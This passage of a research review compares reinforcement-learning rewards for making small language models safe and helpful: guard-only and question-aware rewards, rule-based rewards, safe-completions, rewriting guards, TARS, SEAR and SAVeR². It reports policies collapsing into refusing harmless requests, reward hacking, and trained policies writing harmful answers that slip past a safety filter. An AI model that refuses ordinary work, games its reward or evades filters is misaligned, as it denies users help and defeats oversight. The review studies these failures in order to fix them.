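The three larger policies became less harmful and kept their helpfulness, although the overall helpfulness gains were too small to be meaningful. The 14-billion-parameter policy did better than it had with the reward model included, scoring 2.80 instead of 2.71. Ball and Haupt conclude that the larger policies did not need a reward model to improve, although the theory behind Boundary Guidance gives it a role. They also write that guard-only training matches or beats training on *u* alone. That holds for the larger policies, but the smallest one was 0.98 points less helpful than its counterpart trained on *u*. The finding for the larger policies also depends partly on the judge, since Gemini 2.5 Flash rated two of the three less helpful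 after training.

A reward that is equally high at both extremes of *t* can still make a policy safer if most of its answers start on the safe side. On jailbreak attempts, an answer that starts below 0.5 gets a higher reward by moving towards 0. On ordinary requests, the larger policies' answers already had a *t* close to 0, so the reward left them little to gain. Ball and Haupt do not report how many answers the filter blocked after this training. However, helpfulness on jailbreak attempts rose slightly, whereas it would have fallen if the policies had moved towards 1 there, because the filter would have blocked more answers.

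On this account, the reward's effect depends heavily on the policy's starting point. A policy without earlier safety training might begin with many answers scored above 0.5, and the same reward would then push those answers towards blatant harm.

### The run with PPO

Ball and Haupt repeated the guard-only training of the 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO. It barely changed:

| 7-billion-parameter policy | Helpfulness | Harmfulness |
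|---|---|---|
| before training | 2.72 | 0.19 |
| guard only, GRPO | 2.75 | 0.03 |
| guard only, PPO | 2.68 | 0.16 |

Neither of PPO's changes was statistically significant, so the large fall in harmfulness depended on the algorithm as well as the reward. One likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences in *t*. Another is the KL penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.05 in the PPO run. The published GRPO settings don't include a KL coefficient, so the two reasons are hard to separate.

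Training the half-billion-parameter policy with PPO would have been more informative. If a KL penalty had kept it from collapsing, a developer could use a guard-only reward on a small model with less risk, although the PPO result at 7 billion parameters suggests that the policy might then learn very little.

### Why some policies collapse

Ball and Haupt attribute the collapse to insufficient capacity in the smallest policy. This fits the pattern across sizes, since only the 0.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed under identical training. However, the same policy became both safer and more helpful when *u* was part of the reward, so it was capable of learning both. It also did not obviously fail to optimise the guard-only reward, because refusing everything earns almost the maximum of 0.5 if refusals have a *t* near 0.

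A lack of capacity could still explain why refusals spread, since a small policy may be unable to learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more likely to refuse other kinds. No experiment isolates this effect. Ball and Haupt tested only one policy below 7 billion parameters, in a single training run. Before training, more of its answers to jailbreak attempts had a *t* away from both extremes than the larger policies' answers did, so training had more to change. Policy size also can't be the only cause, because the 7-billion-parameter policy lost much of its helpfulness when Ball and Haupt trained it with a smaller guard.

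A refusal may also be the easiest answer for a guard to classify with confidence. A useful answer must address the particular request, and its *t* varies with topic and wording, whereas one stock refusal fits every prompt. Tests by Feng and colleagues suggest that guards may have learned to treat refusal wording itself as a sign of safety.

GRPO can greatly amplify even a tiny edge of this sort. Suppose the policy answers a request for a recipe eight times, giving seven recipes with a *t* of 0.010 and one refusal with a *t* of 0.002. The margins are 0.490 for the recipes and 0.498 for the refusal, a difference no user would care about. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the refusal has an advantage of +2.65 and each recipe has −0.38. A large policy would hardly ever refuse to give a recipe, so its groups would contain no refusal to reinforce, but a small policy that had begun to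 refuse indiscriminately would produce such refusals regularly.

This mechanism would explain both the collapse and its dependence on size, but it remains a hypothesis. Ball and Haupt do not report *t* separately for refusals and helpful answers to ordinary requests. Checking this would take little compute, because it only requires running the guard on some finished answers, with no further training.

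The mix of training prompts is a third possible explanation. The Qwen team trained only on harmful prompts, where refusing never hurts the user much. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* mixes harmful and harmless prompts to keep its policy from learning to refuse everything. It takes the mixture from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which trained small reasoning models with a recipe called TARS.

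However, harmless prompts are not enough by themselves. They made up more than a third of Ball and Haupt's training set, and the smallest policy still collapsed. They would do very little under the Qwen team's guard-only reward, because giving a recipe and refusing to give one would both earn 1. Harmless prompts protect a policy when the reward for responding to them depends on helpfulness, as it does in the paper on competing rewards.

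Ball and Haupt changed the mix once, adding 1,970 long questions based on Wikipedia to the guard-only training of the 7-billion-parameter policy. Helpfulness rose by 0.07 over the starting policy, compared with 0.03 without the added questions, and harmfulness fell by 0.10, compared with 0.17. The test prompts changed along with the training prompts, and this policy had not collapsed without the added questions, so the result is little evidence of whether they prevent collapse.

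The evidence that the reward itself causes over-refusal is much stronger. When the Qwen team changed the reward but kept the prompts harmful, refusals nearly disappeared. Ball and Haupt added *u* to the reward for the smallest policy, and it stayed helpful. *SafeSearch* (2025) instead removed the helpfulness reward when training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answers questions using a search engine. The model's refusal rate on 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal, was below 15% with that reward and more than doubled without it.

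Using a reward model does not always prevent over-refusal, though. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei et al., 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters against a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The smaller model refused to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. It averaged 21 on three tests of general ability, compared with 33 for the same model trained with DPO. The gap was much smaller at 7 billion parameters, where the model averaged 44 with GRPO and 48 with DPO.

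Haldar and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the policy scored well without doing what the developers wanted. A modified version of GRPO brought the smaller policy's ability score back up to between 29 and 32. Adding direct training on preference pairs raised the score only slightly further, to between 30 and 33, but made the policy much more robust to attacks.

The evidence for blanket refusal in this experiment is weak because it rests on a single published example. The policy also had the worst robustness score of all the versions, which is hard to reconcile with refusing everything. Still, one would expect the recycling answer from a reward model that gives refusals higher scores, as several small ones do. Adding *u* helps only if the reward model scores a useful answer above a refusal.

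## Question-aware guards: letting the reward depend on the prompt

A refusal is a good reply to a request for a bomb recipe but not to a request for a cake recipe. The guard-only rewards could not distinguish between these refusals because both have a *t* near 0. A classifier that reads the prompt could supply the missing information. Ball and Haupt tested one way of using such a classifier, which made all four of their policies less helpful and three of them more harmful.

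### What the prompt can add

Llama Guard 2 already reads the prompt together with the answer, so it can tell good advice about mixing flour and sugar from the same words about bleach and ammonia. But its *t* doesn't reflect what kind of answer the prompt calls for. A developer wants a useful answer to a harmless prompt and a refusal or safe alternative in reply to a harmful one, and *t* is low for all three.

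Ball and Haupt assume a second classifier that reads only the prompt and returns *t_p*, the probability that the request is harmful. Its verdict sets the sign of the reward:

$$
R(x,y) = \begin{cases} t(x,y) - 0.5 & \text{if } t_p(x) > 0.5 \text{ (harmful prompt)} \\ 0.5 - t(x,y) & \text{if } t_p(x) < 0.5 \text{ (safe prompt)} \end{cases}
$$

The reward model's score *u* plays no part. The table compares this reward with the earlier guard-only reward for some invented answers.

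| Prompt | Answer | *t* | \|*t* − 0.5\| | Question-aware reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | 0.02 | +0.48 | −0.48 |
| Harmful | hints at a method | 0.30 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Harmful | gives full instructions | 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Safe | answers usefully | 0.01 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Safe | refuses | 0.02 | +0.48 | +0.48 |

On safe prompts, the two rewards are identical for any answer below the decision boundary. On harmful prompts, a refusal gets the lowest reward instead of the highest. Ball and Haupt chose this reversal, again to make harmful answers easier for the filter to catch.

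### Results for the four policies

The filter, test prompts and grading were the same as in the main experiment. The last column shows how many test answers Llama Guard 2 blocked.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 → 1.88 | 0.27 → 0.27 | 178 → 417 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 → 2.48 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 88 → 360 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 → 2.41 | 0.07 → 0.16 | 55 → 289 |
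| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 → 2.52 | 0.14 → 0.27 | 33 → 305 |

Helpfulness fell by 0.22 to 0.25 for every policy. Harmfulness roughly doubled for Gemma and the 14-billion-parameter policy, and the filter blocked about nine times as many of the latter's answers as before. Each row is again a single training run, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the drops in helpfulness are large and similar across all four policies.

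The next table splits the changes by type of prompt. It leaves out harmfulness on ordinary requests, which barely changed.

| Policy | Helpfulness: ordinary | openly harmful | jailbreak | Harmfulness: openly harmful | jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.62 | +0.12 | −0.06 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.54 | +0.32 | +0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.53 | +0.23 | +0.13 |
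| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.48 | +0.30 | +0.19 |

The smallest policy's overall harmfulness score did not change, but its harmfulness on openly harmful questions rose from 0.35 to 0.65. These questions make up only 11% of the weighted average, so a small drop on the far more common jailbreak attempts cancelled the rise.

The similar losses in helpfulness also have different causes. The three larger policies lost helpfulness almost entirely on jailbreak attempts, whereas the smallest lost most of it on ordinary requests. On ordinary requests, the reward still favours the lowest possible *t*, which is what drove the smallest policy to refuse everything under |*t* − 0.5|. Its loss on these requests was 1.90 then and 0.62 now. The reward now penalised refusals on harmful prompts, which may have kept the policy from collapsing completely.

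### Why this reward failed

Ball and Haupt give two explanations based on reading the answers. First, the reward seems to make the policies refuse harmful prompts less often and write more explicit harmful answers, some of which the filter misses. Second, the filter blocks many more answers in total, and every blocked answer gets the lowest helpfulness score.

They quote two answers from the 14-billion-parameter policy that got past the filter. One apologises for having to provide the information, then lists illegal online communities and explains how to join them anonymously. The other cheerfully offers tips for cheating in a mathematics exam. The apology resembles the refusal sentences that Feng and colleagues used to mislead other guards.

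The reward also conflicts with Ball and Haupt's own theorem, under which raising *t* towards the boundary from below never improves the system. On a harmful prompt, however, an answer that moves from 0.02 to 0.30 gains 0.28 in reward. To get from a refusal to an answer that the filter reliably blocks, the policy has to cross the region where the filter makes the most mistakes.

GRPO makes this crossing more dangerous. If the policy answers a harmful prompt with seven refusals and one hint at a method, the hint gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the lone refusal among the recipes. Training then strongly encourages an answer that the filter would let through to the user.

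Even a policy whose harmful answers were always blocked would gain nothing over one that refuses, because a blocked answer never scores better than a refusal and scores worse than a refusal that explains the danger. On a phone without the filter, the user would get the harmful instructions.

This design therefore failed, but information about the prompt may still be useful. Ball and Haupt used the prompt's label to decide when to reward unsafe answers. A developer could instead use it to decide when a refusal is acceptable or, as TARS does, to choose between a safety reward and a helpfulness reward. Combining the question-aware reward with *u* might also have limited the damage, but Ball and Haupt didn't try this.

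### Harmful prompts with safe answers

A prompt's label can also be a poor guide to what the policy will write. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from seven openly available models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered about 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labeled "malicious" in their source datasets. A language model then judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent.

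Prompt and answer labels agreed for only 50.5% of the 41,944 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. Most of the disagreement came from malicious prompts with safe answers, and at least 93% of the answers to malicious prompts were safe. In one illustration, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing the steps.

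For harmful requests, the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Only 520 of the roughly 3,200 malicious prompts come from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions. The rest are prompt injections, texts that try to override a model's instructions, and complying with one does not necessarily hurt anyone. Also, many of the safe answers were presumably refusals, so blocking those prompts would have made little difference to the user.

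The differences between models are harder to dismiss. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts, but exactly one did so for 159 of these, and all seven did so for only 18. A prompt label cannot capture these differences because it is the same whichever model answers, and it does not change as training changes the policy. If most answers to harmful prompts are safe at the start, as they were for these seven models, a reward that penalises safe answers to such prompts mainly makes the model unlearn good behaviour.

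Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with answers, then tested them with and without the answers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing would score about 0.04. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.89 with the answers and 0.05 without them. The other four scored between 0.65 and 0.71 with the answers and between 0.38 and 0.51 without them. A classifier trained only on prompts might have done better without the answers, but they did not train one.

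The first 30% of an answer was enough for about 85% to 95% of the full-answer score. A filter could therefore stop many harmful answers early, without making the user wait for the end. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a system. An attacker could also ask for a harmless opening to get past the first check.

### Rules for each class of request

A more successful use of the prompt's label is to specify what a good reply looks like. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) assigns each class of request one of three types of reply. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* lists criminal hate speech and instructions for violent crimes among the requests that call for one. A soft refusal also declines, but with more care, for instance by acknowledging the feelings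 of a user who asks about self-harm. The third type, compliance, also covers requests near the boundary, such as classifying a hateful text that the user supplies.

A large language model acts as grader and estimates the probability that simple statements about the answer are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". The training reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities, φ, to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

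$$
R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = u(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)
$$

The reward for a reply depends on the prompt. An apology earns credit when the prompt asks for hate speech, and a refusal loses credit when the prompt asks for a recipe.

To deal with the difference in scale, Mu and colleagues fit the weights instead of choosing them by hand. They generate four answers of known quality to each prompt and adjust the weights until the total reward for every better answer is at least 1 point above that for every worse one. If the helpfulness model gives a 4 to an answer that explains how to commit a crime and a 1 to a polite refusal, the rules have to raise the refusal by at least 4 points relative to the other answer. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

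Members of the research team graded answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them:

| Training signal | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| helpfulness and human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Only 70 of these prompts called for a refusal, so the model trained on helpfulness alone looks safer than it was. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, Llama Guard 2 classified 86% of that model's answers as safe, compared with 99% for the model trained on human comparisons and 95% for the one trained with rules. Training with rules was slightly less safe than training on human comparisons, but it avoided most of the over-refusal.

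The version with human comparisons had initially been much worse, refusing every harmless prompt in the team's evaluation set after the first training run. Mu and colleagues traced this to the reward model's data, which contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless prompts. The small reward models that preferred nearly every refusal had the same problem, though this developer had far greater resources.

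The main policy was about as large as GPT-4, so these results may not carry over to small policies. The method also requires an accurate grader. The smallest one that Mu and colleagues tried judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%, and small graders mostly taught the policy to refuse. This requirement is less of an obstacle for a phone model because the grader is used only during training.

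### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rules that depend on the class of request are unreliable when the same request can be phrased in two ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example with o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. The model complied in detail when asked to calculate the specifications of a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when a request for the same specifications began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

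Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. One model scores the answer's helpfulness *h* and another its safety *s*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$
r = h \cdot s
$$

The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and a value in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a reasoned refusal or a safe alternative.

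The four paracetamol answers show how a product differs from a sum. If we rescale their *u* scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiply them by 1 − *t*, as a stand-in for *s*, the good answer scores 0.64, the vague one 0.49, the unsafe dose 0.15 and the refusal 0. The good answer scores highest without any λ to tune. The unsafe dose still scores higher than the refusal, but that would change if the safety model detected a definite violation and the helpfulness model scored a well-explained refusal above 0.

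Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training using two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful for 53% of prompts and the refusal-trained model's for 30%. On prompts that an automatic grader classified as malicious, the safe-completion model's safe answers scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. That model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were mostly less severe.

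The method still depends on the prompt. Both scoring models take it as input, the prompt's safety category determines which rules apply, and a user who states a clear intention to cause harm gets a refusal even if the requested information is general. Unlike a sign-switching reward, the method never makes a dangerous answer the better one, however harmful the prompt is.

Yuan and colleagues think the method suits stronger models especially well, and they did not test small ones. Writing a useful answer that leaves out the dangerous detail probably takes more skill than refusing. The Qwen team's hybrid reward is somewhat encouraging, because it got a 4-billion-parameter policy to offer safe alternatives, though with some loss of safety compared with blanket refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious, keeping the refusal boundary and steering refusals towards explanations and constructive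 alternatives.

### Guards that advise or rewrite

A guard can also use the prompt after deployment without blocking anything. In Huang, Zhuang and colleagues' *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), the guard outputs a label and a short explanation of the risk. If it flags a risk, the system adds the explanation before the user's query and gives both to the policy.

False alarms do less harm in this arrangement, because they lead to a cautious answer instead of a refusal. This guard also raises fewer of them than Llama Guard 3. It passed 95% of harmless prompts and caught 86% of harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 passed 57% and caught 96%. With the guard's advice, GPT-4o-mini's answers won 69% of comparisons on honesty and 63% on handling noisy text such as typing errors. Those prompts were harmless, however, so the win rates do not show how well a policy follows advice about a dangerous request.

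The whole procedure increased the response time of policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters by 2% to 10% as the share of harmful prompts rose from 0.1% to 10%. With the same guard, the percentage increase would be larger for a smaller policy.

In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained guards with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to rewrite queries. The guard sorts each query into one of four classes, from completely harmless to completely harmful, and the system refuses only queries in the last class. If the guard classed the Wi-Fi question as borderline, it might rewrite it as a question about getting back into one's own network.

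Part of the guard's training reward depends on the prompt's class. Let *x* be the original query, *x′* the rewritten one and *y′* a policy's answer to *x′*. The reward for usefulness is then

$$
R_{\text{use}} = \begin{cases} u(x,y') & \text{harmless or borderline harmless} \\ \tfrac12 u(x,y') + \tfrac12 u(x',y') & \text{borderline harmful} \\ 0 & \text{completely harmful} \end{cases}
$$

For a harmless query, the answer has to serve the original request, so the guard isn't rewarded for changing the subject. For a borderline harmful query, half the usefulness reward comes from answering the safer rewrite. A separate term rewards rewrites that WildGuard classifies as safe. The prompt's class therefore changes how usefulness is scored but never makes an unsafe rewrite preferable.

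Shen and colleagues report F1 scores of 97 to 99 for their guards and below 80 for ordinary ones, but the scoring favors their guards. It counts an error when an ordinary guard flags a harmless query, but not when theirs rewrites one unnecessarily. Their jailbreak test is more informative because it measures the final answers. Without a guard, 74% of 250 attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded, compared with 6.8% with Llama Guard 3 and 2.8% with the 1.5-billion-parameter rewriting guard.

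A guard of that size might fit on a phone, though it would slow the phone down. It generates about 235 tokens per query on average, including its reasoning, and the policy cannot start on the rewritten query until the guard finishes.

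## Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts in 1.5-billion-parameter models

A policy can also reason about the request itself, so the device doesn't have to run a second model. TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trains a small model to write out its reasoning about a request before answering. During training, a moderation classifier scores the answers to harmful prompts, and a reward model scores the answers to harmless ones. Two later methods, SEAR and SAVeR², also score the reasoning, but they differ on whether it should be safe.

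### The three stages of TARS

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an instruction-tuned model with no training in long reasoning. In the first stage, they used DeepSeek-R1 to generate four responses, including reasoning, to each of 1,000 harmful prompts. They removed responses with empty reasoning and trained the model on the remaining examples, about 3,600, for three passes at a low learning rate. The examples did not have to be perfectly safe, because they were meant to teach the format of reasoning and give the later training a variety of responses to choose from.

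In the second stage, they assembled 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The harmful prompts came from two public safety datasets and an automated search for prompts that the model handled badly. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the other half were "ambiguous" prompts from OR-Bench that only sound harmful, such as a request for a tutorial on creating a clearly fictional parody account of a public figure.

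The third stage was GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The reward is

$$
r = f \cdot \begin{cases} 1 & \text{harmful prompt, } m(y) < 0.1 \\ 1 - m(y) & \text{harmful prompt, } m(y) \ge 0.1 \\ \sigma(u(x,y)) & \text{harmless or ambiguous prompt} \end{cases}
$$

Here *f* is 1 if the response has the opening and closing reasoning markers in the right order, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's Moderation API scores only the answer, from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm, such as hate or violence, and *m* is the highest of these scores. The score *u* comes from GRM, an openly available reward model. Training took 5 to 10 hours on four workstation GPUs.

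The question-aware reward that failed in Ball and Haupt's experiment reinforced unsafe answers to harmful prompts. TARS uses the prompt's label only to choose which quality to score, so a safer answer to a harmful prompt never gets a lower reward than a more harmful one.

### What the label changes

The four invented answers about paracetamol show how much depends on the label. The table uses *t* in place of *m* and assumes that all four answers have the correct format.

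| Answer | *u* | *t* | Reward if labelled harmful | Advantage | Reward if labelled harmless | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the daily limit and a warning | 6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.04 | 0.998 | +0.67 |
| B: stays vague | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | +0.65 | 0.881 | +0.38 |
| C: refuses | −4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | +0.95 | 0.018 | −1.72 |
| D: confidently states an unsafe dose | 7 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −1.64 | 0.999 | +0.67 |

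The refusal ranks highest when the prompt is labeled "harmful" and by far the lowest when it is labeled "harmless". TARS takes these labels from the datasets, so training doesn't depend on a prompt classifier, although some of the dataset labels may be wrong. When the label is "harmless", the reward also includes no safety check. The unsafe dose then gets the same advantage as the correct limit, because the reward model gives both high scores and σ shrinks the differences between high scores.

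In return, TARS avoids the difference in scale between the two scores. It gives all answers to one prompt the same kind of score, so it never adds *u* and *m* and needs no weight λ. The developer instead sets the balance through the harmful share *h*, the proportion of harmful prompts in the training set.

The researchers added the threshold of 0.1 to give the policy more freedom to explore. It also gives all clearly safe answers to a harmful prompt a reward of exactly 1, so GRPO cannot magnify tiny differences between those answers into a strong preference for refusing.

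### Results for harmful shares from 0.1 to 0.9

The researchers trained separate models with *h* at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With *h* at 0.7, for example, the training set had 1,400 harmful prompts, 300 ordinary ones and 300 ambiguous ones. They measured attack resistance as the share of 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that a model did not fulfil under four automated jailbreak methods. They measured compliance as the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model did not refuse.

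Across the five models, attack resistance increases as *h* rises, while compliance falls and the reasoning gets shorter. A developer can choose the value of *h*, but has to train a new model to change it.

The researchers compared TARS with three other training methods at the same five values of *h*, using the same prompts and a similar amount of computation:

- Supervised training copied eight DeepSeek-R1 responses per prompt.
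- A variant of DPO learned from pairs of responses that the TARS reward had ranked.
- Reinforcement learning without reasoning used the same rewards, but the model had seen only answers in the first stage and wrote only answers in the last.

TARS had the best curve. Changing *h* had little effect on supervised training or DPO, and supervised training did poorly on prompts unlike its training data. More computation and better-selected examples did not fix this. Reinforcement learning without reasoning beat supervised training with reasoning, so a model too slow to reason on a phone could still gain from the split rewards.

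The first stage alone made the original model much less likely to refuse and slightly safer. Reinforcement learning then made it safer still, but somewhat less helpful. General ability did not fall much. With *h* at 0.5, TARS scored higher than the original model on some mathematics and science tests and slightly lower on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

TARS also had a better trade-off than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A version of Llama-3-8B trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output, came closer to TARS. The published version had been trained on XSTest's questions, so the researchers retrained it without them, and it then did slightly worse than TARS. A similar Mistral model with 7 billion parameters had been trained into a defence of writing gibberish, which counted as refusal. On 500 ordinary requests from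 real users, TARS did better than both published circuit-breaker models. None of these larger models had been trained with the TARS recipe, so the comparison reflects training more than size.

### Harmful prompts alone, ambiguous prompts and a single reward model

In early runs, the researchers trained only on harmful prompts. The reward soon reached its maximum, and responses became much shorter as the model defaulted to refusing. When one such model was asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions might help someone injure a player, and declined. When some first-stage examples had empty reasoning, the later model skipped reasoning and just apologised. Qwen3-4B had also defaulted to refusing when the Qwen team trained it on harmful prompts with a guard-only reward.

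A model trained with *h* at 0.5 answered the football question at length. Some of its advice was poor, such as keeping the feet still and aiming for the top of the crossbar, but the compliance measure counts any answer other than a refusal as compliant.

Adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without lowering attack resistance. The improvement was clearest when *h* was 0.5 or more. A model trained on ordinary instructions learns to help with requests that look harmless, but training on ambiguous prompts penalises it for judging a request by its wording. The test questions came from a different dataset than the training prompts, so the model had not simply memorised which questions to answer.

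Using separate rewards barely changed the trade-off between safety and compliance. When the researchers used GRM's score for harmful prompts as well, the resulting models lay on nearly the same curve but covered less of it. The moderation classifier let developers move further towards safety, with the usual loss of compliance. Most of the improvement in Ball and Haupt's Qwen policies likewise came from the reward model.

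Heavier supervised training in the first stage, with a higher learning rate and twice as many passes, led to a narrower range of trade-offs after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety. As evidence, they had each first-stage model write eight answers to every harmless training prompt, and the lightly trained model's best answers scored highest. But its average score was also higher, 0.91 compared with 0.85 for the heavily trained model, so it may have been a better model to start from.

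### SEAR: rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

TARS scores only the answer, so the model's reasoning can be a formality after it has already decided how to respond. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* argues that such reasoning is common in models with safety training. On 1,000 harmful prompts, four openly available models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters rarely considered how they might comply. When their reasoning did become harmful, their answers tended to be harmful too.

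The paper's method, Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning (SEAR), rewards the model for thinking through the harmful reading of a prompt and then answering safely. The hope is that a model that has explored what a harmful answer would involve can better recognise requests that only sound harmful. With *z* for the reasoning and *y* for the answer, the objective is

$$
\max \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[r_h(z) + r_s(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[r_i(y)\big],
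$$

$$
r_h(z) = \min\big(m(z),\,0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - m(y),
$$

with a KL penalty. The cap of 0.3 is there to avoid paying for extremely harmful reasoning. The reward for harmless prompts, *r_i*, is the average of the Skywork and GPT-5-mini scores. Half the prompts were harmful, and training started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had completed the first stage of TARS.

Giving the whole response one reward, *r_h* + *r_s*, made training unstable. Answers to harmful prompts soon reached the classifier's maximum safety score, after which differences in reward within a group came only from the reasoning. Training kept making the reasoning more harmful, and this spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. The researchers next excluded responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, but then the reasoning became less harmful, the opposite of what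 they wanted. Safe reasoning and safe answers usually went together in the starting model, so training on the remaining responses made both safer.

Their solution was to compute two advantages for each response, one for the reasoning tokens and one for the answer tokens. For example, in a group of four responses, two might have harmful reasoning with an *r_h* of 0.3 and two harmless reasoning with an *r_h* of 0. One of the two with harmful reasoning also has a harmful answer with an *r_s* of 0.2, while the other three answers have an *r_s* of 1. With a single reward, every token of the response with the harmful answer gets an advantage of −1.57, so training discourages its reasoning as well as its answer. With separate rewards, its reasoning gets +1.00 and its answer −1.73, so training encourages the harmful reasoning and discourages only the harmful answer. When the rewards were separated,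 the reasoning became moderately more harmful and the answers stayed safe.

The paper sums up attack resistance *s* and compliance *c* in one number, their quadratic mean:

$$
\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}}
$$

SEAR scored 0.930 with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.909 for the 7-billion-parameter TARS model. The researchers also reproduced TARS-style training at 1.5 billion parameters, which rewards only the safety of the answer on harmful prompts, and that model scored 0.892. A version of SEAR with one reward for the whole response scored 0.910, so about half of SEAR's gain over the reproduction came from rewarding the reasoning on harmful prompts as well as the answer, and the other half came from separating the rewards.

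These gaps are small, and the quadratic mean is an odd way to measure a trade-off because it favours lopsided models. A model that refused everything would have an *s* of 1 and a *c* of 0 and score 0.71, slightly more than one with 0.70 on both. The researchers found that quality varied within and between training runs, so they averaged the weights of four runs for each model they trained themselves. This makes the comparison with their reproduction fair, but the 7-billion-parameter TARS model did not have its weights averaged in this way.

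With SEAR, a model can still produce harmful content in its reasoning, which the scores don't reflect because they count only the final answer. In the paper's example, the model responds to a prompt about blackmail by planning threats and demands in its reasoning before it refuses. A company that runs a model on its own servers can hide such reasoning, but on a phone, a user with access to the model's raw output could read it.

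### SAVeR²: mirrored rewards for benign prompts

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, take the opposite view of harmful reasoning. They want the reasoning to name the danger without exploring it, and they penalise harmful content anywhere in the response. Their smallest policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o graded its responses to harmful prompts on four qualities, each from 0 to 1:

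$$
r_{\text{harmful}} = r_{\text{risk}} + r_{\text{clean}} + r_{\text{agree}} + r_{\text{useful}}
$$

The first term rewards reasoning that identifies the risk, and the second rewards a response free of harmful content. The third rewards agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and the last rewards constructive advice alongside a refusal. For each prompt, a different language model prepared notes for the grader, such as a list of harmful details to watch for.

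For benign prompts, the rewards mirror these:

$$
r_{\text{benign}} = r'_{\text{risk}} + r'_{\text{agree}} + r'_{\text{useful}}
$$

The policy still has to consider safety, but it now earns the first term for concluding that the request is harmless. To earn the other two, its answer must follow from that conclusion and help the user. On the question about killing a Python process, the reasoning should recognise that the user wants to stop a program, and the answer should explain the command. An apology would lose points even after correct reasoning. Under the grading instructions for benign prompts, any answer with harmful content also scores 0. TARS lacks this check when it scores a confidently stated unsafe dose.

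Sun and colleagues also try to stop safety training from damaging other abilities. They train on mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time, and compute one gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) for safety, *g_s*, and one for these tasks, *g_r*. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$
\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r
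$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, *g_r* is (1, 0) and *g_s* is (−1, 2). The corrected safety gradient is then (0, 2), which no longer pushes the first weight in the direction that would hurt the other tasks. The guarantee holds only for very small steps, so performance on those tasks can still drop somewhat.

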